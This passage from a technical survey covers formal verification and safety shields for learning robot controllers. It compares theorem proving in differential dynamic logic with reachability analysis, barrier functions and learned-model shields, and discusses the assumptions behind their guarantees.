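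They say the shields provably prevent crashes, but that claim is too strong for this simulator. The theorem holds only if the environment behaves like the model, and the false crashes show that this one does not. The absence of crashes in the shielded runs is therefore a good test result rather than a proof of safety.

Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and concluded that the simulator was wrong. They acknowledge that they could have built a different model that describes the command with the target speed. They had a document to settle the question, but many projects don't. For a car on a real road, agreement between the model and the simulator would not be enough, because both have to match the car.

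### Joining the two proofs by machine

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X checks the proof about the physics, and NCubeV checks the network. A theorem on paper states that the two results together imply safety, but no program checks that both are about the same system. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, including Samuel Teuber, who developed VerSAILLE, criticise this gap in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026).

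The cruise-control example, as printed, shows how easily the halves can become inconsistent. In its differential equation, a positive acceleration closes the gap to the car ahead, while in its guards a positive acceleration opens it. KeYmaera X could not prove that a model mixing the two conventions is safe, because such a model allows collisions. But if the model were consistent and the network used the opposite sign, neither tool would detect the mismatch.

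Daggitt and colleagues address this with a small language called Vehicle. An engineer writes the condition on the network once, and Vehicle translates it into the forms needed to train a network to satisfy it, check the trained network with the verifier Marabou, and state the result in a theorem prover. Vehicle now supports four general-purpose provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra, but not KeYmaera X.

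Their standard example is a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading *x* and the previous one *y*, and returns a change of velocity *u*. The condition on the network is

`|u + 2x − y| < 1.25` whenever *x* and *y* both lie between −3.25 and 3.25

Daggitt and colleagues proved in each of the four provers that a car whose controller meets this condition never leaves the road. The proof treats the network as an unknown function and assumes only that it meets the condition. An engineer can therefore replace the network with another that meets the same condition without changing the proof.

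They also proved safety for a simulated medical device in which a network sets the dose of the antibiotic vancomycin from five measurements of the patient. The drug's concentration changes continuously, so this proof needs calculus, for which Rocq has well-developed libraries. The proof is about 1,200 lines long. According to Daggitt and colleagues, it is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

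Vehicle doesn't pass the network's weights to the provers. It passes them the condition that Marabou has already checked, as an axiom or an assumption. Users therefore have to trust both Marabou and Vehicle's translation, because an error in either could lead to a false theorem, whereas a fault in the search procedures of KeYmaera X cannot. Daggitt and colleagues consider a translation error unlikely because the language is so small. They see no practical alternative to this approach, since earlier attempts to represent a trained network inside a prover ran into trouble with the network's size.

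With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file so it can detect if someone later replaces the network with an unverified one. The versions for Isabelle and Imandra lack this check. Marabou is also limited to linear conditions. The crosswind condition is linear, but a guard with a braking distance is not, and would need a tool like NCubeV instead of Marabou.

### Repairing a controller after a failed check

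An engineer whose network fails the check can retrain it, as in the cruise-control and highway studies. But retraining changes the whole network, so it may remove one unsafe action and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the decisions that cause the failure. It works on a type of learned controller that divides the states into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each, so it can replace the action in one cell without changing the others.

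The right cell is hard to find because the action that made a collision unavoidable may come many steps before the impact. ReachECO calculates which states the controller can reach, and when it finds a collision among them, it searches backwards for the latest point where another action would still have avoided it. After the repair, it recalculates the reachable states, because the repair has changed them. If the set of reachable states stops growing and contains no collision, the controller is safe for unlimited time.

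A known invariant makes this search much shorter because it identifies the doomed states in advance. On the cruise-control task, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average for verification and repair without an invariant, and 3 seconds when given the exact border between safe and doomed states.

With the same information and a larger range of distances, ReachECO repaired all five test controllers in about 2 seconds each and changed about 8 percent of their behaviour. A loop that alternated between NCubeV and retraining took about half an hour on average and changed 48 percent. But that loop worked on ordinary ReLU networks, which are much harder to analyze, so the repair method doesn't account for all of the time difference.

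Kresse and colleagues also report a simulated car that had no failures in 1,000 runs but did not pass the check. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed. The check may have found a real but rare fault, like those of the second highway network. It may also have raised a false alarm, because ReachECO overestimates the set of reachable states and, unlike NCubeV, has no exact final step.

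A repaired controller has been compared to a shield built in ahead of time. The repair overrides the learned policy in a few places and needs no safety calculations while the robot is running. The method has so far worked only on systems with few variables.

### How large a network can be

Each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, so the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. A network with 32 units has about 4.3 billion possible patterns, and one with 270 has about 10⁸¹. Most never occur for any input, which is the only reason NCubeV can handle the aircraft networks. These networks have 270 units each and were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024. Prebet and colleagues reduced their second network to two layers of 16 units because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units.

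The time a check takes also depends on the number of inputs. Checking the cruise-control network, which has 256 units and two inputs, took two minutes. Checking the small highway network took almost two hours, probably in large part because its inputs describe up to five cars. In the worst case, the running time of the exact solver in NCubeV's last step grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs.

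Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but they check a narrower property, such as whether slight changes to one image can alter the network's output. A safety proof has to cover every input inside the invariant.

Policies that learn from camera images, like those of Hunt and colleagues, are hard to verify both because the networks are large and because the invariant describes gaps and speeds, while the network's inputs are thousands of pixels. To check the network, an engineer would need a formula describing every image the camera might produce when the robot is 2.3 m from the wall, in any light and with any boxes in view. Without such a formula, the engineer can't specify precisely what the verifier should check, so the robot has to keep its shield.

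## Other ways to keep exploration safe, and what theorem proving adds

Every shield needs a way to decide which actions are safe. Engineers can prove actions safe in dL, compute the safe actions numerically, which takes less insight, or estimate them from data, which requires no hand-written model. Every method must identify the states from which a collision is unavoidable.

### Shields computed from finite models

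In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield by examining every state of a finite model, as a model checker does. The engineer supplies the model of the environment and a safety requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The shield is the solution of a game in which the robot picks actions and the environment responds in any way the model allows. A program removes the forbidden states, then keeps removing states from which the environment can force the robot into a removed one, until there are no more to remove. The shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

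One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and to limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six more. The program calculated this limit automatically in less than a second, from a game with 602 states. In a driving simulation, the shield took two seconds to compute. The learner using it never crashed, while an unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training.

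This automation is the method's main attraction, but its main weakness is that it needs a finite model. For a robot with continuous motion, the engineer has to divide positions and speeds into cells and allow for every motion that could start anywhere in a cell. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for the aisle robot's gap and speed, but a trillion for a system with six variables.

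The shield also permits every action once the environment does something the model rules out, because the game then counts as won. Justified speculative control at least restores its restrictions when the observations match the model again.

Sometimes no action is completely safe, for example when a ghost in the game Pac-Man might turn either way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) handles such cases with a Markov decision process, a model that gives each outcome of an action a probability. The model checker Storm calculates the risk of each action, and the shield blocks actions that are too risky. The shield therefore guarantees safety only with some probability. The researchers applied the method to many models of roughly a million states each, for Pac-Man and for a warehouse with several corridors. Later work on such shields includes *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic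 Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns models learned from data.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can reach. Working backwards from the forbidden states, it finds the states from which the system can no longer avoid them. The most general version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance, and stores a value for every point on a grid of states. The sign of the value shows whether the controller can still avoid the forbidden states.

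For the aisle robot, this calculation would reproduce the curve `v²/(2B) = d` as a table of numbers. A grid with steps of 1 cm and 1 cm/s, up to 10 m and 3 m/s, has 300,000 points, which a computer can handle easily. The calculation doesn't require anyone to guess an invariant, and it also finds the best fallback action in each state. It works for complicated physics and for forbidden regions of any shape.

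The difficulty is again the number of variables. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, put the practical limit at four state variables. Braking strength is a constant, but covering 100 possible values of it would still increase the table to 30 million entries, whereas the dL guard represents it with the symbol *B*.

Set-based reachability encloses all possible motions in simple shapes and follows them forward in time, so it needs no grid. The computation grows much more slowly with the number of variables, but the shapes contain states the robot can't reach, and this excess can build up from step to step. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe a shield of this kind that ran on simulated quadrotors and on a physical model race car. The three learners with dL monitors in the survey ran only in simulation,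 on grid worlds and cruise control.

Other researchers replace the grid with a neural network that approximates its values. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that this has made collision avoidance possible in more complex navigation tasks. But a network with a small average error can still be wrong about a particular state, so the guarantee is no longer absolute unless someone also verifies the network. Training the network on a real robot may also be dangerous.

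### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula *h* that is zero or positive in the states the robot should stay in and negative in all others. The controller may let *h* shrink, but only slowly when *h* is close to zero. A simple version of this condition is `h′ ≥ −κh`, where `h′` is the rate of change of *h* and κ is a positive constant the engineer chooses.

The aisle robot's margin `h = d − v²/(2B)` is such a function. It changes at the rate `−v(1 + a/B)`, so the condition on the acceleration is

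`a ≤ B(κh/v − 1)`

For a robot moving at 2 m/s, with maximum braking of 2 m/s² and a gap of 2.3 m, the margin is 1.3 m. If κ is 1 per second, the robot has to brake at 0.7 m/s² or more. If κ is 2 per second, it may accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s². When the margin reaches zero, only full braking satisfies the condition, whatever κ is.

The mathematics of barrier functions is close to the dL rule that checks rates of change, and a theorem prover can verify a barrier function just as it verifies an invariant. Barrier functions are attractive because they are fast to use. In many robots, the action enters the equations linearly, so finding the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Krasowski and colleagues cite a pendulum and a car-following task in which a learner with a barrier function converged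 faster than an unprotected one.

However, the condition has to hold at every instant, and a real computer checks it only at intervals. Suppose the aisle robot uses κ = 2, accelerates at the permitted 0.6 m/s² and decides again after half a second. By then it is moving at 2.3 m/s with a gap of 1.225 m, but needs 1.32 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s. The dL guard would have allowed at most 0.46 m/s², because its model includes the delay *T*. The designer of a barrier function can add a margin for the delay, but has to justify it separately.

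Finding *h* is often the hardest part, especially among moving obstacles. Researchers increasingly train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, penalising violations of the condition at sampled states. Manganaris and colleagues point out that such a network may still violate the condition elsewhere. Some methods therefore use a solver to search for violations and retrain the network on any it finds.

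### Models learned from data

All these methods need a model before the robot starts to learn. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) instead presents SPICE, which learns the model during training and analyses it at every step. The analysis uses a weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on a program's inputs that guarantees a given property of its outputs. In SPICE, the program is the learned model, the inputs are the robot's next few actions, and the property is that the robot avoids the forbidden states.

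At each decision, SPICE approximates the learned model near the current state with linear equations and an error bound. It then works backwards from the safety condition to derive linear inequalities on the planned actions. Among the plans that satisfy these inequalities, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the learner's proposal.

In their example, a car moves at 0.9 and must not exceed a speed of 1. Each step lasts 0.1 time units and may add an error of up to 0.01 to the speed. Looking two steps ahead gives two conditions on the accelerations a₀ and a₁:

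`0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1` and `0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1`

If the learner proposes an acceleration of 1 and the car cannot brake, SPICE reduces it to 0.8, which leaves no room to accelerate in the second step. If the car could brake in the second step, 0.9 would be acceptable.

Under SPICE's theorem, the state after *i* steps is safe with probability at least `(1 − δ)^i`, where δ is an upper bound on the probability that the model's prediction is off by more than the allowed error. The guarantee covers only the steps within the horizon, so a short horizon can let the robot enter a state where a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the aisle robot has a perfect model but looks only two decisions ahead. At 2 m/s and 2.3 m from the wall, it could accelerate at 1 m/s² for half a second and then brake fully for another half second without touching the wall, so the acceleration would be allowed. But it would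 then be 17.5 cm from the wall at 1.5 m/s and need 56 cm to stop, a collision it would have detected by looking three decisions ahead.

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other learners on ten simulated tasks. One, constrained policy optimization, limits the expected cost. The other uses a neural network that predicts the long-term danger of an action. These are the safety violations during training on four of the tasks, and the totals for all ten:

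| Task | Constrained policy optimization | Danger-predicting network | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| All ten tasks | 13,727 | 8,181 | 4,607 |

They report average reductions in violations of 89 percent against the first rival and 73 percent against the second, the danger-predicting network. The second figure depends heavily on the mountain car and the first obstacle task. Without those two tasks, the same kind of average gives a reduction of only about 8 percent. The network did better than SPICE in three tasks, possibly because it can recognise dangers beyond SPICE's horizon.

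SPICE also has no protection in its first round of training, when it has no model yet. It is still the most widely applicable of these methods, because the engineer only has to describe the forbidden states. Its results are not comparable with the zero violations of Fulton and Platzer's monitored car, because that car had a correct model from the start.

### The methods compared

| | Finite-model shield | Reachability | Barrier function | SPICE | dL proof |
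|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the guarantee | Unlimited, or a probability | Unlimited if it yields an invariant set, otherwise limited | Unlimited | A few steps, with a probability | Unlimited |
| Time | Separate steps | Continuous or separate steps | Continuous | Separate steps | Continuous motion between separate decisions |
| Parameters | Numbers | Numbers or ranges | Usually numbers | Learned from data | Symbols |
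| State variables | Few | About four on a grid, more with simple shapes | Many, if someone knows a suitable function | Many, if a linear model fits nearby | Few in examples so far |
| Engineer's work | Finite model and requirement | Equations and forbidden states | Equations and a suitable function | Forbidden states | Equations, invariant and proof |
| Work while running | Table lookup | Lookup or set calculation | Small optimisation problem | A few small optimisation problems | Evaluating a formula |
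| After a change | Recompute | Recompute | Check or replace the function | Learn from new data | Insert new numbers, or prove new equations |

The row on time matters because a model that records only the robot's position at each decision can miss a collision between decisions. At 2 m/s with two decisions a second, the aisle robot moves a metre per step, so such a model would let it pass straight through a person half a metre wide. An engineer can prevent this by including the whole path in each step, but has to remember to do so, whereas a dL proof covers the path automatically.

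Theorem proving takes more human effort than the numerical methods, and better software reduces that effort only partly. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for hybrid-system proofs in the general-purpose prover Isabelle. The framework can use Isabelle's existing libraries, such as those for trigonometric functions, and the paper reports that it performs at least as well as specialised provers on essential tasks.

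In their main example, an aircraft avoids another by either flying straight or turning. A person had to supply an invariant for each manoeuvre, and the software did most of the remaining work. The theorem's starting condition requires only that the aircraft have not yet collided. If they are already very close, neither invariant holds and the controller has no permitted action, so the theorem is true there only because the model has no runs.

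### Masking, replacing or projecting unsafe actions

After a shield identifies which actions are safe, it still has to keep the learner from taking an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, and projection swaps it for the closest safe one.

They tested all three on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. They computed the set of safe states the same way every time, so the experiments compare ways of correcting actions but not ways of computing that set.

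All three methods kept the learner safe throughout, while the unprotected learners violated the limits even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average, and the shield intervened less often than it did with projection.

The aisle robot shows one reason projection can do badly. At 2 m/s and 2.3 m from the wall, projection reduces a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² to 0.46 m/s², the most the guard allows. That uses up the whole safety margin, so full braking is the only safe action left at the next decision. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few projections in a row likewise left the learner with hardly any safe actions. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution.

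The weaker results for continuous masking in this comparison are not strong evidence against masking in general. With discrete actions, masking is easy to implement and performed well, but for continuous actions Krasowski and colleagues had to devise their own simple version. It works only if the safe actions form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. Our robot's accelerations range from −2 to 1 m/s², so the centre is −0.5 m/s². Near the wall, the robot has to brake harder than that, so no such box exists.

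A shield also affects what the learner learns from each step. If the learner proposes to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the training program must credit the reward to one of the two actions. In these experiments, crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, particularly for PPO, the algorithm that Hunt and colleagues used. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, but an action substituted by the shield does not.

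The best results came from crediting the proposed action and subtracting a small penalty whenever the shield intervened. Learners trained this way earned more reward than the average unprotected learner. The penalty also favors policies that brake by themselves near the wall, which random replacement does not.

But a penalty does not always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner that found the best path had no penalty. It ranked three actions by preference, and the shield took the first safe one. Evidence is also mixed on which action should replace an unsafe one. One study of energy systems in the survey found that a fixed fallback worked better than random safe actions.

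### Looking ahead and adapting to new obstacles

Most shields intervene only at the last moment, so a robot may move back and forth at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this by checking several steps of the learned policy in advance. If any step could be unsafe, the program makes a temporary copy of the learner's Q-table and simulates many moves nearby with the shield active. It updates the copy from these simulations and uses it to choose the next action.

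Every action must still pass the shield's ordinary check before the robot carries it out, so errors in the simulation can reduce the robot's reward but not its safety. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path, and the method worked without further training when the test environment differed from the training one. The proof that it finds the best path applies only if the simulation model is complete, the program looks far enough ahead and nothing else in the environment changes.

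A numerical shield depends on where the obstacles are, so a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves needs a new shield after each discovery. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) divides the area around a robot into cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Even its coarsest grid has 400 cells and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, far too many to prepare a shield for each in advance.

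Their method prepares one shield for each cell. When the robot sees several obstacles, the method permits only the actions that all their shields allow. This can leave some states without any action, so the method then removes the actions that could lead to those states. Combining several models in μlearning can also leave no permitted action, but Fulton and Platzer assume that a common safe action exists.

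The preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the size of the cells. Adapting to a new arrangement was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch, but still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average. The simulated robot makes ten decisions a second, so the slower cases are still too slow for real-time use.

To stay safe beyond the range of its sensors, the robot treats everything it cannot see as an obstacle. If the new shield has no safe action in the current state, the robot keeps following the old one, which is still valid because the obstacles don't move. This guarantees safety indefinitely, but the robot got stuck in some simulations.

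A dL guard avoids this kind of recomputation because the obstacle's position is a symbol in the formula. The proof by Mitsch and colleagues covers any number of obstacles, including moving ones. The proof is simple because braking is a fallback for all obstacles at once.

### Where theorem proving loses

Manganaris and colleagues divide methods for verifying learned robot policies into discrete abstraction, reachability and certificate functions such as barriers. Theorem proving in dL has no category of its own, which suggests that it still plays a small role in robot learning. Manganaris and colleagues also find that methods with stronger guarantees generally cover only simpler robots, and dL is at the end with strong guarantees and simple robots.

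Robots with many state variables are the most obvious problem. An arm with six joints has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a humanoid has several times as many. The decision procedures for arithmetic slow down far too quickly as variables are added to handle models of this size. An engineer can sometimes treat a walking robot as a point with a known stopping distance, but someone must then prove that the whole body can always stop within that distance, which may be harder than the original proof.

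Contact is difficult for another reason: a robot that packs boxes has to touch them, so a proof that it keeps its distance from everything is useless. dL can describe an impact, as in the bouncing-ball example, but a hand with ten possible points of contact has 1,024 combinations of touching and not touching, each with its own equations. The forces also depend on friction, which engineers rarely know precisely. Learning-based methods have made more progress here. Manganaris and colleagues report monitors that detect failures of real one-armed and two-armed robots while they handle objects. These monitors often rely on examples of failures or on signs of unusual behaviour, and they give much weaker guarantees than a proof.

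Some tasks also lack a known fallback. The aisle robot can always brake, but a walking robot that stops its motors mid-step falls over, and a quadrotor that switches off its propellers falls out of the air. Keeping such machines safe requires a controller that continually corrects its actions and a set of states from which that controller is sure to succeed. Even the automated search in CESAR is poorly suited to these machines, because it starts from plans that keep to one action or switch actions only a few times.

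For their quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues used an algorithm that computes both the controller and the safe set. A theorem prover could in principle check the result, but the set is a list of inequalities in six variables, the kind of formula that KeYmaera X handles poorly.

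## What the guarantee assumes and what it does not cover

A shielded robot is guaranteed never to reach a forbidden state, however long it runs and whatever it learns, if seven premises hold. The first two are that the theorem is true and that its safety condition describes what people want. The next three are that the robot starts inside the invariant, that the model allows every motion that occurs, and that every measurement is as accurate as the proof assumes. The last two are that the computer decides on time and the motors and brakes obey it, and that its program computes the test ModelPlex derived.

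In slides for a talk, Fulton and Platzer ask why a program might fail despite a proof, and give two possible reasons: the proof was wrong, or the model was not accurate enough. The longer list is more useful to an engineer, because some failures are much easier to notice than others:

| Premise | Main support | Example of a failure | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | Small prover core, formal checks of dL | An arithmetic solver accepts a false inequality | Probably not, unless a second tool checks the proof |
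| The safety condition is the right one | People read it | A collision at full speed counts as safe | Only a careful reader, or after an accident |
| The robot starts inside the invariant | A check at start-up | The computer restarts while the robot is rolling | Yes, if the sensors work |
| The model allows every real motion | Measurements, model monitor | The floor is wet | Often, but only afterwards |
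| Measurements are accurate enough | Calibration | A sensor always reads 10 cm too far | Often not |
| Decisions come on time and the hardware obeys | Timing tests, maintenance | The program freezes | Only with a separate device |
| The program computes the proved test | Verified compilation | A number overflows | Rarely, without a proof or a well-aimed test |

### Trust in the prover

KeYmaera X can prove a false theorem if there is a mistake in its core, in dL itself or in the tools it relies on. In *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*, Mitsch and Platzer (2020) count about 7,000 lines in the core, its parser and its links to arithmetic solvers combined, out of about 64,000 in the whole program. In its predecessor, KeYmaera, a mistake in any of about 136,000 lines could have produced a false theorem.

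A small core matters because this kind of mistake is hard to find by testing. A test fails if a change stops the prover from proving something it could prove before, but as Mitsch and Platzer point out, nobody notices if the change lets it prove something false.

The core contains 54 axioms, which are ordinary dL formulas with placeholders. To use one, the prover substitutes concrete formulas for the placeholders. For example, the axiom for assignments is

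`[x := f] p(x) ↔ p(f)`

In words, *x* has a property after the assignment exactly when the assigned value has it. A careless substitution could replace *f* with 1 and all of *p* with "x = 1", which gives `[x := 1](x = 1) ↔ x = 1`. The left side is always true, but the right side is true only if *x* was already 1. The core has to reject such substitutions, and the code that handles substitution is its most complex part, according to KeYmaera X's documentation, *package core*.

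Even a flawless program would be unreliable if the rules of dL were wrong. In *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues therefore used two general-purpose provers, Isabelle and Coq, to prove that the rules never derive an invalid formula from valid ones. They developed the two versions largely independently, with about 14,600 lines in Isabelle and 25,800 in Coq.

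This work exposed a bug in the part of KeYmaera X that renames variables. Setting *x* to the value of *x*′ makes *x* equal to *x*′. The faulty code could turn this into the claim that setting *y* to the value of *x*′ makes *y* equal to *y*′, which is false whenever *x*′ and *y*′ differ. The developers fixed the bug, and no existing code had depended on it. Renaming had been the only part of the core without a mathematical proof behind it, and Bohrer and colleagues found no bugs in the other parts.

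Neither version covers the arithmetic at the end of a proof. In *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X*, Mitsch (2021) explains that the core accepts facts about real numbers from a trusted solver. The solvers are Mathematica and Z3, both large programs that other organisations develop. A solver bug could therefore let through a false inequality like the one behind the faulty guard for light braking.

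Some solvers produce a proof that a small program can check, but making them fast enough for large problems was still an unsolved challenge when VeriPhy appeared in 2018. An engineer can reduce the risk of a wrong answer by giving each inequality to two unrelated solvers. In the Isabelle framework of Huerta y Munive and colleagues, outside provers search for a proof, and Isabelle then reconstructs it from theorems it has already checked, so a bug in an outside prover can waste time but cannot create a false theorem.

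The prover is still probably the most reliable part of the guarantee. The light-braking guard, the reversed sign and the missing clock reset described earlier are all mistakes in formulas that people wrote, not faults in KeYmaera X.

### The right condition and the right starting state

A prover can't detect that a safety condition is too weak. The main example for VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues' system for turning proved models into machine code, is a robot in a corridor. The controller sets the robot's speed directly, up to a maximum *V*, at least once every ε seconds. It may drive if the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle is at least ε*V*, and it may always stop. The safety condition is `d ≥ 0`.

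This condition allows the robot to reach the wall at full speed, as long as it goes no further. In the model the robot can do this because it stops instantly at its next decision. On the real robot, Bohrer and colleagues added a safety margin that prevents this. But the theorem would still hold without the margin, so an engineer has to check the formula for unwanted events that it permits.

The starting condition is easier to check, and a program generated by VeriPhy does not begin to control the robot if the check fails. But the condition must hold again at every restart. If the aisle robot's computer restarts while the robot is rolling at 2 m/s, 80 cm from the wall, no controller can prevent a collision, because the robot needs a metre to stop.

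### Physics, sensors and timing

Engineers check the model with measurements beforehand and with the model monitor while the robot runs. How early the monitor detects a mismatch depends on how strict it is. For the corridor robot, VeriPhy replaces the exact test `d⁺ = d − vt⁺`, which sensor noise would make useless, with a looser one. It requires only that the robot has enough room for the rest of the cycle:

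`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε` and `d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

The safety proof needs no more than this, and the looser test causes far fewer false alarms, but it also misses early signs of trouble. Suppose ε is 0.22 seconds and a faulty motor drives the robot at 50 cm/s instead of the requested 25. Starting 58 cm from a wall, the robot covers 10 cm in a cycle of 0.2 seconds, twice the predicted distance. The test requires only 0.5 cm to remain, so the robot passes. After five such cycles the robot is 8 cm from the wall, and the guard still permits driving because it requires only 5.5 cm. The robot hits the wall 0.16 seconds later, before the next check. A stricter monitor with a tolerance of a few centimetres would have raised an alarm after the first cycle.

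Even an exact test can miss a constant sensor error. If the sensor always reads 10 cm too far, the measured distance still shrinks at the predicted rate, and the guard and the monitor both use the same wrong number. A second sensor of a different type would reveal the error. With cameras, the detector can also miss objects altogether.

The theorem about VeriPhy's machine code assumes exact measurements, although Bohrer and colleagues note that the same method could represent a measurement as a range. Their real robot's laser sensor was wrong by up to 3 cm and had a detection rate of about 94 percent. If each control cycle had an independent 6 percent chance of a missed obstacle, the sensor would miss one about every three seconds.

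The limit on reaction time usually rests on measurement as well. The corridor robot's control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, mostly because the program had to read the distance sensor through slow Python code, and the experiments used 220 milliseconds as the limit. The generated program clears unused memory after every cycle to keep its timing predictable. It can detect a late cycle only once it is running again, so the robot needs a separate timer that applies the brakes if the program freezes.

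The guarantee also depends on the motors and brakes behaving as modelled. The corridor robot takes about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed, whereas it is modelled as stopping instantly, so Bohrer and colleagues subtracted the stopping distance from the sensor reading. This works for a slow robot, but the aisle robot, at 2 m/s, would need a correction of one metre, so its model has to include braking.

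### From the formula to machine code

A correct formula can still give a wrong result on a real computer. Suppose a programmer writes the aisle robot's guard with ordinary 32-bit integers and measures distances in micrometres. The robot's speed is then 2 million micrometres per second, and its square is 4 trillion, but the largest number such an integer can hold is about 2.1 billion. On most computers the result wraps around to about 1.4 billion. The program then calculates a braking distance of 0.35 mm instead of a metre, so it lets the robot keep driving.

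VeriPhy prevents such errors with a chain of proofs. It starts with a model that KeYmaera X has proved safe and an ordinary controller that nobody has verified, which could be a neural network that is still learning. Three steps follow:

1. KeYmaera X derives the monitors, builds a shield around the controller and proves that the resulting program preserves the safety of the model.
2. The program's real numbers become intervals of 32-bit integers. A proof in Isabelle shows that each interval contains the true value.
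3. CakeML, a compiler that researchers have proved correct, translates the program into machine code for ordinary processors.

In step 2, a number that is too large becomes "infinity", so it can't wrap around to a smaller one. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the required gap lies between 1.99 and 2.01 m and the measured gap between 2.00 and 2.02 m, either could be larger, so the result is "unknown" and the program uses the fallback.

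VeriPhy also reduces the need to trust KeYmaera X. It exports the finished proof, which can have about 200,000 steps, to an independent checker that Bohrer and colleagues verified in Isabelle. Checking takes 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot. A logical mistake would have to get past both programs, but the checker still assumes the arithmetic facts without proving them.

Several other parts remain unproved. People wrote the checker's parser and translated some definitions between provers by hand. The code that reads the sensors and commands the motors is ordinary software. VeriPhy also assumes that the learner cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. The theorem no longer applies if the machine code runs out of memory and stops.

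### Tests on real robots

Bohrer and colleagues tested the corridor controller on a GoPiGo3, a small commercial robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. One controller was correct, and another was designed to switch to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took control when the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away from it. The robot also stopped in front of an approaching obstacle and followed one that moved away.

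These tests show that the generated code runs fast enough on cheap hardware and that the monitor lets the robot get close to obstacles without constant false alarms. They are weak evidence about crash rates because the paper does not report the number of runs. The controllers were fixed programs, so the tests do not show how the system would work with a controller that learns.

In simulation, the researchers added large disturbances and obstacles that deliberately drove into the robot. The monitor detected these violations of the model. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the robot safe, but the caption of the corresponding plot describes collisions caused by the environment. The theorem no longer applies after such a violation, so either result is consistent with it.

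The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists a 2019 paper on a "safety net" for ground robots that follow waypoints. Later work used games between a controller and its environment to make the method more robust and extend it to more kinds of models.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran a related project in 2019 called MAVeRiCK, short for "A ModelPlex Approach to a Verified Robotics Code Kit". *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built on earlier proofs about aircraft collision avoidance to design a fallback controller for path planning. The laboratory then applied the approach to a watchdog that keeps autonomous aircraft inside a test range. The watchdog must act before an aircraft reaches the boundary, because the aircraft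 can't stop in the air. The article reports no measurements from either project.

### What crash-free runs can show

Suppose a robot crashes with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of *N* runs without a crash is (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 95 percent confidence, the highest crash rate compatible with a perfect record is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

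`(1 − p)^N = 0.05`, so `p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N`

Feng and colleagues' trains had a risk budget of one in ten million per episode. Confirming that figure by testing would take 30 million episodes without a crash. If an episode on a real robot lasted a minute, one robot would need 57 years of continuous operation, and a fleet of 1,000 would need three weeks. A robot whose risk was exactly one in ten million would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, so a robot would have to be much safer than that to be likely to pass.

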